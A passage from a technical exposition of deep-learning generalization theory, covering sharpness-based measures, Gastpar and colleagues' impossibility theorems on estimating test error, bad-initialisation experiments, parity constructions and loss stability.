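where $s^2$ is the variance of the errors that remain on the training set. The algorithm's settings now appear next to the sharpness. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the TPV at the same minimum. The derivation assumes that the remaining errors are small but not zero. In a network that fits its targets exactly, as the two-weight network does, $s^2$ is zero, SGD stops moving, and the formula gives zero however sharp the minimum is.

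Arpit also proves that, for very wide networks and large samples, TPV computed on the training inputs approaches TPV on test inputs. The proof assumes equal noise in all directions, but in experiments on 324 synthetic set-ups, with noise from either SGD or the labels, the two values agreed closely over more than five orders of magnitude, even for networks with a single unit per layer. The agreement broke down with only 10 training examples. It was just as close for networks with large generalization gaps as for the others. This agreement makes TPV easy to estimate from training data, but it gives no information about the gap.

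Whether TPV tracks test loss has to be tested empirically, and Arpit did so mostly with label noise. This involves adding small random errors to the network's own outputs, training it briefly on these noisy targets, and measuring how far its predictions move. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed architecture and varying regularization, the relation between TPV and test loss was U-shaped. Among networks with a low training loss, lower TPV went with lower test loss. Once regularization was strong enough to cause underfitting, TPV kept falling while the test loss rose. The same TPV can therefore correspond to a low or a high test loss, and one needs the training loss to tell which.

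Within the low-loss range, TPV computed from training data ranked five regularization recipes consistently with their test loss for each architecture. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, lower TPV generally went with higher accuracy. When Arpit fine-tuned four of these networks on pet photographs with 10% of the labels wrong, the relation was clear within each network but weaker across networks. As with the soft rank, these results are rankings, not estimates of the error rate.

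Sharpness did worse in one test. Arpit trained the same network with seven strengths of weight decay and asked which version would suffer least from later training on noisy labels. TPV under label noise, computed on the training set, identified the most robust version. The trace of $G$, a stand-in for the Hessian trace, did not correlate positively with sensitivity. The formula for SGD noise does contain the Hessian trace, but Arpit ran no new experiments on test error for that case and relied on earlier studies of flat minima.

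## Why no measure works for every training algorithm

Sharpness and related measures worked best when the networks being compared came from similar training procedures. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any estimator that receives only the training data and the trained model must have some limit of this kind. The proof doesn't depend on how the estimate is computed, so it also covers measures not yet invented.

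### What the theorems ask of an estimator

A network's architecture fixes the set of functions it can compute, called its **hypothesis class**, $\mathcal{H}$. A data distribution is realizable if some function in the class labels every example correctly. Gastpar and colleagues consider only realizable distributions, which makes their negative result stronger, because an estimator that fails on these distributions also fails on any larger set that includes them.

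Let $\operatorname{err}_D(h)$ be the test error of the function $h$ on the distribution $D$, and let $A(S)$ be the function that algorithm $A$ returns for the training set $S$. The class is $(\varepsilon, \delta, n)$-estimable if there is a single function $E$ such that, for every algorithm $A$ and every realizable distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\Big[\,\big|E(A(S), S) - \operatorname{err}_D(A(S))\big| < \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

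For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 50{,}000$, $E$ would have to come within 2 percentage points of the test error for at least 95% of training sets as large as CIFAR-10's. $E$ must be fixed before the algorithm and data source are chosen, and it must work for all of them.

The formal definition of overparameterized also depends on a choice of distributions. It starts with a finite list of realizable distributions, from which one is drawn at random. An algorithm $(\alpha, \beta, n)$-learns the list if, given $n$ examples from the drawn distribution, it reaches a test error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. The setting is overparameterized if no algorithm can do this. The usual textbook definition of learning requires success on every distribution in the list. Gastpar and colleagues average over the list because this gives a stronger theorem,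 in which each estimator fails for many combinations of algorithm and distribution, not just one.

The **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, connects networks to this definition. When there are two possible labels, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can produce all $2^{1000}$ labelings of some set of 1,000 inputs, and theorists say it "shatters" this set.

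Large networks have large VC dimensions. Under mild assumptions, the VC dimension of a network with three or more layers grows at least in proportion to its number of connections. The construction by Zhang and colleagues shows that a two-layer network with as many weights as the one in the running example could fit any labels on about 823,000 images, so its VC dimension is at least about 823,000.

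### One model, two test errors

Theorem 1 of the paper covers every overparameterized setting, and Theorem 2 applies it to a class with VC dimension $d$. The proof is easiest to follow with $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 500$. Suppose the network shatters a set of 1,000 photographs, and a coin flip decides the true label of each one. The training set is 500 random draws from these photographs, with their labels. The test error is the error rate over all 1,000.

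Now compare two algorithms. The lucky algorithm has one labeling built in and returns it whenever the training data agree with it. This labeling happens to be the true one, so the test error is zero. The guessing algorithm picks at random among all the labelings that agree with the training data. It gets every training photograph right, but its labels for the others are coin flips. At least 500 photographs are missing from the training set, so it mislabels about 250 or more, and its test error is at least about 25%. (The draws can repeat, so a typical training set has only about 394 different photographs, and the error is nearer 30%.)

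The estimator receives a training set and a labeling. Since a coin decided every label, each labeling that agrees with the training data is equally likely to be the true one. The lucky algorithm's output is therefore a uniformly random choice among these labelings, and so is the guessing algorithm's. Every combination of training set and labeling has the same probability under both algorithms, so any number computed from the training set and labeling, such as a sharpness value, has the same distribution under both.

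An estimate below 12.5% is too low by more than 12.5 points if the model came from the guessing algorithm. An estimate of 12.5% or higher is too high by at least 12.5 points if the model came from the lucky algorithm. The estimates have the same distribution for both algorithms, so the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1, apart from the small chance that the guessing algorithm does unusually well. For instance, an estimator that always outputs zero is always right for the lucky algorithm and almost always fails for the guessing one. If the model is equally likely to come from either algorithm, every estimator fails at least about half the time.

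In general, the guessing algorithm has an error of about $(d-n)/2d$ or more, and the halfway point between this and zero is

$$\frac{d-n}{4d} = \frac{1{,}000 - 500}{4 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{1}{8}.$$

So when the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, every estimator is off by about 1/8 or more on roughly half of these combinations of algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues put the share at 49% or more. This minimum error is 0.23 for a network with a VC dimension of 823,000 and 50,000 training examples, and it approaches 1/4 as the VC dimension grows.

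We can turn the guessing algorithm into many deterministic ones by making its random choices in advance, fixing which labeling it returns for each possible training set. Each of these algorithms fits its training data, and the theorem averages over all of them.

Theorem 1 replaces the coin flips with any list of distributions that no algorithm can learn. The guessing algorithm then returns each labeling with the probability that it is the true one, given the data. Because no algorithm can learn the list, this one has an error of at least $\alpha$ with probability greater than $\beta$. Comparing it with the lucky algorithm, as before, shows that the class isn't $(\alpha/2, \beta/2, n)$-estimable.

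How far this result applies to photographs depends on the coin-flip labels. Gastpar and colleagues stress that the setting is simple, since it needs only a small collection of natural images and a training set half that size. But the theorem averages over all labelings, and almost all of them are as patternless as the random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Real labels depend on what is in the picture, and networks learn them. If we consider only distributions that some algorithm can learn from the available data, the setting isn't overparameterized in the formal sense, and the theorem doesn't apply. An estimator could still be accurate there, but whoever proposes it would have to specify which distributions it covers.

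Gastpar and colleagues also give a shorter argument that applies especially well to sharpness. Suppose an upper bound on test error rises with sharpness and, for simplicity, always holds, not just with high probability. Consider the algorithm that returns the flattest model that fits the training data. In an overparameterized setting, there must be some distribution on which this algorithm has a test error above $\alpha$, so the bound for the flattest model must also be above $\alpha$. The model that computes the true labels also fits the training data. It can't be flatter than the flattest model, so its bound is at least as high, but its test error is zero. The bound is therefore too high by more than $\alpha$ for any algorithm that returns this model. Training for flatness doesn't avoid the problem, because the flattest model itself does badly on this distribution.

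### Weights instead of functions

The theorems might not apply to sharpness, because they are about functions and sharpness depends on the weights. By the rescaling argument, one function can have many sharpness values, and the weights may carry information about test error that the function lacks.

The weights might help estimate test error for a particular algorithm, but they don't help for all algorithms together. We can choose one weight vector for each function the network can compute, such as $(1, 1)$ for $f(x) = x$ in the two-weight network. The sharpness at the chosen weights then depends only on the function and the training data, so the theorems cover it. If the lucky algorithm and the guessing algorithm both return the chosen weights, any estimate computed from weights and data has the same distribution under both, and it fails as before.

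An estimator that works for every algorithm has to work for these two, so access to the weights doesn't help. Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness don't help either. They remove the dependence on scale, but both algorithms return the same weights for the same function, so scale plays no part in this failure.

### SGD from bad starting weights

SGD can behave like the lucky algorithm, which has the answer before training starts. If SGD's starting weights already compute the true labels and the loss can reach exactly zero, as the squared loss can, then the gradient is zero on every batch and the weights never change. The same happens if the starting weights fit the training data but mislabel most other images. SGD with no restriction on the starting weights therefore includes algorithms much like the two in the proof.

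Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) give a less artificial case in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They built starting weights that lead SGD to a poor solution, without using the true labels. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. Then they trained a randomly initialised network on this set until it fitted the labels or, for some architectures, stopped improving. They used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the original images with their true labels.

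Liu and colleagues did this for four architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image collections, with five runs per setup. Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy in nearly all cases and took about as long from either kind of start. Its test accuracy was much lower from the bad start, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within 0.005 points of 100% in every case.

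| Training on the true labels | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In the first row, both networks have the same architecture, training images, learning rates and batch size, yet one has a test error of 15% and the other 44%. An estimate based only on those settings and the perfect training score would be the same for both, so it would be off by at least 14 points for one of them.

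Liu and colleagues write that each addition in the other rows largely undoes the effect of the bad start by itself, and that any two remove it. For ResNet18, momentum alone brought the results from the two starts within 0.2 points of each other. They used only standard learning rates, and note that plain SGD might escape a bad start with an enormous learning rate for a few steps. How long the start matters therefore depends on the rest of the training procedure.

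They attribute the bad results to how little the weights moved. Plain SGD moved ResNet18's weights by 0.95 times the length of the final weight vector from a random start, but by only 0.21 times that length from the bad start. From the bad start, SGD made the small changes needed to fit the true labels and left most of the earlier solution in place.

An estimator that receives the weights might well tell the two networks apart, so this experiment doesn't show that sharpness fails. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the sharpness of the loss, but other properties of the trained weights that they measured did separate good solutions from bad ones. The badly started networks had larger norms and misclassified images more often after small changes to the input.

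The closest evidence on sharpness itself comes from *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), which reused the recipe to get a network with zero training loss and a test accuracy of 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at those weights. SGD with random noise in the labels moved away to flatter minima, and its test accuracy came within 1% of that of ordinary SGD from random initialisation. In this case, sharpness ranked the bad solution and the better ones in the right order, but it did not give an estimate of their test error.

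SGD can reach the same sharpness from different starting weights. In a matrix-factorization problem that *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) reproduces, this happens with starting weights of very different scales, although the sharpness at the start depends strongly on the scale.

The suggestion about SGD specifies random initialisation, which excludes deliberately bad starts. Random starts also give fairly consistent results. The plain-SGD accuracy of 84.8% varied by only about 0.2 points across the five runs. An estimator can therefore treat SGD with random initialisation as a single algorithm, without knowing which random weights each run started from.

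### Which bounds the theorems cover

Researchers can accept the theorems and still disagree about which published bounds they cover. Gastpar and colleagues take what they call an expansive position, counting a bound as independent of the algorithm if its formula uses only the hypothesis class, the training data and the trained model. By this standard, the theorems cover bounds based on VC dimension, the size of the weights, and the margin (the distance from the training examples to the boundary between classes). They also cover PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior and sharpness measures such as $1/\sigma^2$.

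Other theorists use the terms "algorithm-dependent" and "algorithm-independent" differently. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) calls VC bounds algorithm-independent and stability bounds algorithm-dependent, and treats a PAC-Bayes bound separately from both. The review *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes stability as an alternative way to get algorithm-dependent bounds, which implies that some other kinds of bound are algorithm-dependent too. These other bounds give different limits for different functions in the class, so the limit depends on which function the algorithm returns. In this broader sense, a sharpness bound depends on the algorithm because the algorithm produced the weights.

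This disagreement is mostly about words. The theorems apply to any bound that would stay the same if a different algorithm had returned the same weights from the same training data. Sharpness would stay the same, so the theorems apply to it. A PAC-Bayes bound centred on the starting weights could change, because the other algorithm might have started from different weights.

PAC-Bayes bounds are also the hardest case for the expansive position, because some of them give useful numbers. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bound for some real overparameterized networks. Gastpar and colleagues reply that the theorems don't rule out success in a particular case. They argue that, for any fixed list of priors, such a bound must be loose for about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, so its success on handwritten digits relies on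 unstated assumptions. One such assumption, they suggest, is that SGD on this architecture is likely to find a flat minimum near its starting point. This is a claim about one algorithm and certain data that could be checked.

A deeper objection is that requiring tightness for every algorithm and every distribution is too strict. An engineer has one algorithm and a few datasets, and can compare a bound with the measured test error in those cases. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge this view. They also concede that the formal definition of overparameterized might not fit the cases that people care about. In one version of their abstract, they state that "none of these bounds are tight", but in the published version they claim only that none are uniformly tight and add that other interpretations of the results are possible.

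*In search of robust measures of generalization* (2020), a NeurIPS paper, had already set a strict standard by scoring generalization measures on their worst results, where earlier work had used average correlations. An older impossibility result applies only to bounds that hold uniformly over a fixed set of models. As *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that such bounds must be vacuous in deep learning, because these sets contain models that memorize noise. A sharpness value at one trained model isn't a bound of this kind. Gastpar and colleagues call this result and their own technically incomparable, since the earlier one concerns a linear classifier, Gaussian data and a specific form of SGD.

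The strict standard seems fair for a bound stated without conditions, because an engineer can't tell from its statement where it will be loose. It seems less fair for a measure proposed for one use. Gastpar and colleagues in effect ask anyone who proposes a tight bound for an overparameterized setting to either name the distributions on which it is tight or state assumptions about the training algorithm. Those assumptions have to be strong, because a further theorem limits what an estimator can do even with a complete description of the algorithm.

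## What knowing the algorithm adds, and where it stops helping

An estimator can work for both the lucky and guessing algorithms in the proof, but only if its input includes which one returned the model. The lucky algorithm returns its built-in labeling only when that labeling has matched 500 randomly drawn examples. A labeling that is wrong on more than 2% of the photographs would match all 500 less than once in 20,000 tries, so an estimate of zero is nearly always within 2 percentage points of the test error.

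The guessing algorithm mislabels, on average, half of the photographs missing from its training set. To estimate its test error, we need the probability that a new photograph is missing from that set. The Good–Turing estimator (1953) estimates this probability as the fraction of training examples that occur exactly once. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, describe it as the classical solution to this problem, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 500 draws from 1,000 photographs, about 61% of the examples occur once. Half of that is about 30%, which is the guessing algorithm's typical test error.

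### What the estimator receives

Gastpar and colleagues call an algorithm $A$ $(\varepsilon,\delta,n)$-estimable if there is an estimator $E$ such that, for every realizable distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\Big[\,\big|E(A, S) - \operatorname{err}_D(A(S))\big| < \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The definition is the same as before, except that $E$ now takes a complete description of the algorithm instead of the model it returned. This allows a different rule for each algorithm, but each rule must still work for every realizable distribution.

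This change helps most with the constant algorithm, which returns the same function whatever the data, because its training error estimates test error as well as a validation error would. With 50,000 examples, the training error is within 1 point of the test error for all but about one in 11,000 training sets. Using training error as the estimate for the true-label network of the running example gives zero, but that network's test error is about 14%.

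SGD with fixed settings also fits the definition. A computer generates the random starting weights and batches from a number called the **seed**, so SGD is deterministic once the seed is fixed. Gastpar and colleagues point out that an estimator can compute the output of a deterministic algorithm. It can rerun the training on $S$ to get the same weights, then measure their sharpness in any of the ways described earlier. It can also measure quantities that can't be computed from the final weights alone, such as how far the weights moved or how sharp the loss was at every step. So any limit on estimators that know the algorithm also applies to sharpness.

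When the seed is random, Gastpar and colleagues define the test error as the average over the algorithm's random choices. Feldman and colleagues give the estimator the seed and ask for the error of that particular run. This choice makes little difference when different random starts lead to nearly the same accuracy, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but it can matter a great deal in other cases, as the parity example below shows.

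### Two families that look alike

Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper limits what an estimator can do even with all this information. It splits the list of distributions into an easy family, which the algorithm learns, and a hard family. No algorithm can learn the whole list from $n$ examples, so this one must do badly on at least one distribution in the hard family.

Suppose the algorithm's test error is always below 5% on the easy family, and at least 45% for nine out of ten training sets from the hard one. Suppose also that training sets from the two families look much alike, with a **total variation distance** of at most 0.1 between their distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

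A high estimate (25% or more) is off by more than 20 points when the training set came from the easy family. A low estimate (below 25%) is off by more than 20 points when the algorithm has failed on the hard family. The estimate depends only on the training set, and training sets from the two families have nearly the same distribution, so the probability of a high estimate on the easy family and the probability of a low estimate on the hard family add up to at least 0.9. After we subtract 0.1 for the hard-family training sets on which the algorithm does well, the two failure probabilities add up to at least 0.8. On one of the families, the estimator is therefore off by more than 20 points at least 40% of the time.

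In general, suppose the easy family has $T_0$ distributions, the hard one $T_1$, and the list $T = T_0 + T_1$. No algorithm $(\alpha,\beta,n)$-learns the list, ours $(\varepsilon,\delta,n)$-learns the easy family, and the total variation distance is at most $1-\gamma$. The theorem states that no estimator comes within $(\alpha-\varepsilon)/2$ of the test error with a failure probability below

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\gamma - \left(1 - \beta\frac{T}{T_1}\right) - \delta\left(1 + \frac{T_0}{T_1}\right)\right].$$

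The example has $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta T/T_1 = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0$, which gives $\eta = 0.4$.

An algorithm's test error is harder to estimate when the algorithm does better on the easy family. If its error on that family were below 1% instead of 5%, the unavoidable miss in the estimate would rise from 20 to 22 points. Gastpar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between learning and estimability. The guessing algorithm's error, for example, is easy to predict because the algorithm learns nothing about unseen photographs.

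When training sets from the two families are easy to tell apart, the distance is close to 1, $\gamma$ is close to 0, and Theorem 3 gives no limit. CIFAR-10 with its true labels is easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10 with random labels. Photographs of ships, for example, have features in common, and a simple statistical check on the training set can detect whether the labels follow them. So Theorem 3 doesn't prevent an estimator from telling apart the two networks in the running example.

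### Parities

A parity function looks at a fixed subset of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Three input bits have eight subsets, so there are eight parities. Suppose the input 100 has the label 1 and the input 010 has the label 0. Then the subset contains the first bit and not the second, but these labels don't determine whether it contains the third, so two parities fit the data. One returns the first bit, and the other returns 1 when exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. They disagree whenever the third bit is 1, which is half of all inputs.

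Suppose the learner always picks the smaller subset, so it returns the first bit. Its test error is 0 if the first bit is the true function and 1/2 if the other parity is. An estimator that is given the learner, the two examples and the distribution of inputs still can't tell which case holds. If both are equally likely, the best guess is 1/4, which is always off by 1/4. Any other guess is further off in one of the two cases. The same is true for every pair of independent examples, meaning pairs whose inputs differ and are both nonzero, which make up 42 of the 64 possible draws.

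A network trained by SGD with a fixed seed receives the same two examples whichever parity is true, so it takes the same steps and ends at the same weights. The Hessian depends only on the weights and the training data, so it is also the same. Every sharpness measure therefore has the same value in both cases, even though the network predicts perfectly in one and no better than chance in the other.

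Suppose the learner chooses between the two remaining parities by a coin flip that depends on the seed. Averaged over seeds, its test error is 1/4 whichever parity is true, so an estimate of 1/4 is exactly right under the averaged definition. But each trained model has an error of either 0 or 1/2, and an engineer deciding whether to use a particular network needs to know that network's error.

A third independent example would settle the matter, but larger problems have the same difficulty with larger samples. Feldman and colleagues give a version for every sample size $n$, with inputs of $n+2$ bits, in which no estimator has a mean squared error below 1/36, a typical error of about 17 percentage points. Another of their constructions has only $2n^2$ possible inputs, for example 500,000 when $n = 500$, and the mean squared error still can't be below 1/576, a typical error of about 4 percentage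 points.

Gastpar and colleagues prove their figures for learners with a **linear bias**. Such a learner has a favoured family of functions for each sample size, and returns a member of that family whenever one fits the data. For two examples and three input bits, the family could be the four parities that ignore the third bit. Gastpar and colleagues also extend parities to $q$ labels, for prime $q$, by using weighted sums of the inputs modulo $q$. Two different functions of this kind agree on only one input in $q$, so choosing the wrong one gives incorrect labels on most inputs.

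| Learner | Possible test errors | Unavoidable miss | Probability of a miss that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels, any learner with a linear bias | 0 or 50% | 25 points | at least 14% |
| 2 labels, deterministic, at least 6 examples | 0 or 50% | 25 points | at least 32% |
| 11 labels, any learner with a linear bias | 0 or 91% | 45 points | at least 40% |

With 11 labels, guessing a test error of 0 or 91% by coin flip is right half the time, and no estimator can be right more than about 60% of the time. The general argument of Theorem 3 gives only 2.5% for two labels, and Gastpar and colleagues needed a separate proof to get 14% and 32%. The general argument is weaker for two labels because random binary examples are often redundant. When the sample is only as large as the number of undecided bits, it determines all of them about 29% of the time, compared with about 90% for 11 labels.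 The theorem needs a learner that does well on the easy family, but with two labels the learner is unreliable even on its favoured parities.

Gastpar and colleagues connect parities to neural networks by citing a proof that simple fully connected networks can represent them, and a 2020 result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that SGD can learn a suitable subset of them on specially chosen architectures. The theorem can therefore apply to networks trained with SGD. But it would apply to an ordinary image classifier only if that classifier had a similar bias towards functions that disagree on a large share of inputs.

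### Biases that make an algorithm unstable

In their 2025 follow-up, Gastpar and colleagues replace the linear bias with a more general condition. They also change the standard of success, so that an estimator must be accurate with high probability over both the training set and the random draw of a distribution from a fixed collection. This makes negative results stronger, because an estimator that fails the new standard also fails on at least one distribution in the collection, but it makes positive results weaker, because an estimator that meets the standard can still be inaccurate on a few distributions.

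The condition on the algorithm concerns a set of functions $F$. An algorithm is **$F$-interpolating** if it returns a function from $F$ that fits the training data whenever there is one. For two labels, written as $+1$ and $-1$, the set $F$ is **$\varepsilon$-orthogonal** if every two different functions $f$ and $g$ in it satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,g(x)]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a uniformly random input. The product is $+1$ where the functions agree and $-1$ where they disagree. So with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, any two functions disagree on between 49% and 51% of inputs. Parities are the extreme case, with $\varepsilon = 0$.

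One lower bound applies when $F$ is nearly orthogonal and contains about $2^m$ functions, where $m$ is the number of training examples. There is then a collection of distributions, all labelled by functions in $F$, on which every estimator is off by about 1/4 or more with a probability of at least 0.16. With this many functions, $m$ examples are just too few to identify the true one. For example, with 10 examples, $F$ has about 1,024 functions. Each wrong function fits all ten labels with a probability of about 1/1,024, so on average about one wrong function fits them all. Exactly one does about 37% of the time. The algorithm has then picked either the true function or the wrong one, and the estimator can't distinguish the two cases, so it misses by about 1/4 half the time. This case alone accounts for about 18%, close to the theorem's figure.

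The other lower bound applies to any class with a large VC dimension $d$. If there are at most $\sqrt{d}/10$ training examples, the class contains a subset $F$ for which no estimator is reliable for any $F$-interpolating algorithm. Over a suitable collection of distributions, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.

The training set must be far smaller here than in Theorem 2, which allowed up to $d/2$ examples. For a two-layer network of the running example's size, the known lower limit on the VC dimension was about 823,000. Its square root is about 907, so the theorem is certain to apply only to training sets of up to 90 images. To cover 50,000 images, the theorem would need a VC dimension of at least 250 billion. Gastpar and colleagues list the range between $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ as an open question, and with this value of $d$, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 fall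 in that range.

Even when the sample is small enough, the theorem applies only if the training algorithm is biased toward the particular set $F$. It shows that such a set exists inside every rich class, but not that SGD on a standard image network is biased toward it.

### Loss stability

The test error of an $F$-interpolating learner is hard to estimate because a few examples can completely change the model it returns. Suppose that the true function in the three-bit example depends on the first and third bits, and that the training set has a third example, the input 001 with the label 1. The three examples determine the function, so the learner's test error is 0. Without the third example, the learner returns the model that outputs the first bit, and its test error is 1/2.

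**Loss stability** rules out this behaviour. An algorithm is loss-stable on a collection of distributions if its test error changes little when some of the training examples are removed. Gastpar and colleagues prove that sufficiently loss-stable algorithms have tight generalization bounds on that collection. The proof uses an estimator that needs only the algorithm and its training set. As Feldman and colleagues describe it, the estimator trains a model on all but $k$ of the examples and measures its error rate on the $k$ left out. This estimates the test error of the model trained on the smaller set, and stability means that the model trained on the full set has nearly the same test error. With $k = 5{,}000$ and a true error of 14%, chance differences in the left-out images typically shift the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

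Loss stability is a much weaker condition than uniform stability, which Zhang and colleagues had already ruled out as an explanation of their results. Uniform stability limits how much removing one training example can change the loss on any example, including the removed one. An algorithm that fits random labels can't satisfy it, because the network labels an image correctly if it was trained on it but otherwise has to guess among ten classes. Loss stability limits only the change in overall test error. With random labels every network has a test error of about 90%, so removing images can't change it much. In the running example, SGD could therefore be loss-stable on both the true and the random labels, although experiments would have to test whether it is stable on the true ones.

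Proofs of stability for real training procedures are scarce. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer derived stability bounds for SGD, but for networks these bounds weaken as training gets longer. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies when the smallest-norm network that fits the data is stable, but SGD need not return that network. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* recommends stability because other bounds contain a term for how strongly the trained weights depend on the data, and according to the survey no usable limit on this term is known for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

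A stable algorithm also isn't necessarily accurate. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, note that an algorithm that always returns a constant function is perfectly stable but statistically meaningless. They prove lower bounds on the error of stable methods. These theorems don't rule out an algorithm that is both accurate and loss-stable on the data at hand, which is what an engineer would want.

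### The uncertainty that remains after seeing the data

The 2025 paper also relates tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's test error. Suppose again that the distribution $D$ is drawn at random from a collection. Several distributions may still be possible after we see the training set $S$, and the conditional variance measures how much the algorithm's test error varies among them. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$*, summarize the result by stating that tight bounds exist if and only if $\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{err}_D(A(S)) \mid S)$ is small.

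A standard fact about averages explains most of this. For any estimator $E$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(E(S) - \operatorname{err}_D(A(S))\big)^2\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{err}_D(A(S)) \mid S\big)\Big],$$

and the two sides are equal when $E(S)$ is the average test error over the distributions that remain possible, weighted by their probability. In the parity example the error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16 and the typical miss is 1/4, as before.

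An estimator of test error based on sharpness alone can never have a smaller mean squared error than the best one based on the whole training set. Sharpness can therefore fail in two ways. The training set may not determine the test error, in which case no measure computed from it can fix the problem. Or the training set may determine the test error, but reducing 50,000 labelled images to one number discards the relevant information. In the second case, a better measure could fix the problem.

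Gastpar and colleagues still ask whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. The conditional variance seems to come close, but it is nearly the same thing as how well the best estimator does. They presumably want a property of the algorithm, such as some form of stability, that one could check without first solving the estimation problem.

### Earlier limits for known algorithms

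Before these results, theorists had mostly asked whether knowledge of SGD could make proofs by **uniform convergence** work. Such proofs bound the largest difference between test and training error over a set of models that includes the one training returns. The random-label experiment showed that the set of all models a network can represent is too large for this bound to be useful, so the natural fix was to keep only the models that SGD returns.

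Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, narrowed the set of models as far as possible. In three examples, using a linear classifier, a wide network and an infinitely wide one, they kept only the models that gradient descent returns on the given distribution. All of these models have a test error of at most some small $\varepsilon$, but uniform convergence over them still can't prove a bound better than $1-\varepsilon$ on the gap between training and test error.

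The linear classifier shows how this happens. Each input has a part that determines its label and many coordinates that are pure noise. Gradient descent learns the informative part, but the weights also pick up a small trace of the noise in each training example. Reversing the sign of the noise in every example gives a training set that is just as likely as the original, but the classifier trained on the original gets all of it wrong because the traces now push its predictions toward the wrong label. The noise in fresh examples is unrelated to the traces, so the test error stays small. The set of models therefore contains a classifier with an error near 0 on new data and an error of 100% on a typical sample, and a uniform bound has to account for that gap.

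This argument rules out a method of proof, but the test error in its example is still easy to estimate. Every model there has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, so an estimator that always outputs zero is accurate. Gastpar and colleagues prove something different, because the training sets in their constructions don't determine the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

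Their experiments are more directly relevant to the PAC-Bayes bounds that use sharpness. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits with training sets of different sizes $m$, using SGD with a batch size of 1, until it classified 99% of the examples correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell as $1/m^{0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and two published bounds that contain such norms grew as $m^{0.68}$. The bounds behaved better for larger batches.

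The main term of the simple PAC-Bayes bound centred on the starting weights is proportional to the distance divided by $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Given this growth in distance, the term shrinks at best as $1/m^{0.1}$ if the network tolerates the same noise $\sigma$ at every sample size. A hundred times more data would then cut the bound by a factor of 1.6 and the test error by a factor of 7. For the bound to shrink as fast as the test error, $\sigma$ would have to grow with the size of the training set, so the networks would have to become flatter as they moved further from their starting weights.

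*Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds* (Bartlett and Long, 2021) studies linear regression with more weights than examples, where the algorithm returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data. It considers bounds that depend only on the returned model, the number of examples and the permitted failure probability. Under a mild condition, any valid bound of this kind must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess error goes to zero. Sharpness also depends on the training inputs, through the Hessian, so the result doesn't cover it directly.

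In 2020, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro gave a partial answer for a similar regression problem. They confirmed that uniform convergence in its usual form can't explain why the solution with the smallest norm does well, even for a set of models tailored to the algorithm and the distribution. But they could explain it by bounding the test error of only those models with zero training error and a small norm. This weaker form of uniform convergence works because the bound no longer has to cover models that fit the training data badly. Their result concerns one linear model with a known kind of data.

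A post on the forum LessWrong calls the paper by Nagarajan and Kolter *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list both negative results and positive signs, and write that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks. Their more cautious judgment seems fairer, since each negative result depends on a constructed distribution or a particular form of bound.

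### What sharpness still needs

Gastpar and colleagues ask that a tight bound come with either a named set of distributions or assumptions about the algorithm. Theorem 3 shows that the assumptions about the algorithm must imply that it can't learn any easy family of the kind the theorem uses. Knowing that the algorithm is SGD from random initialisation meets neither requirement, because it doesn't restrict the data and SGD learns some of these families on some architectures.

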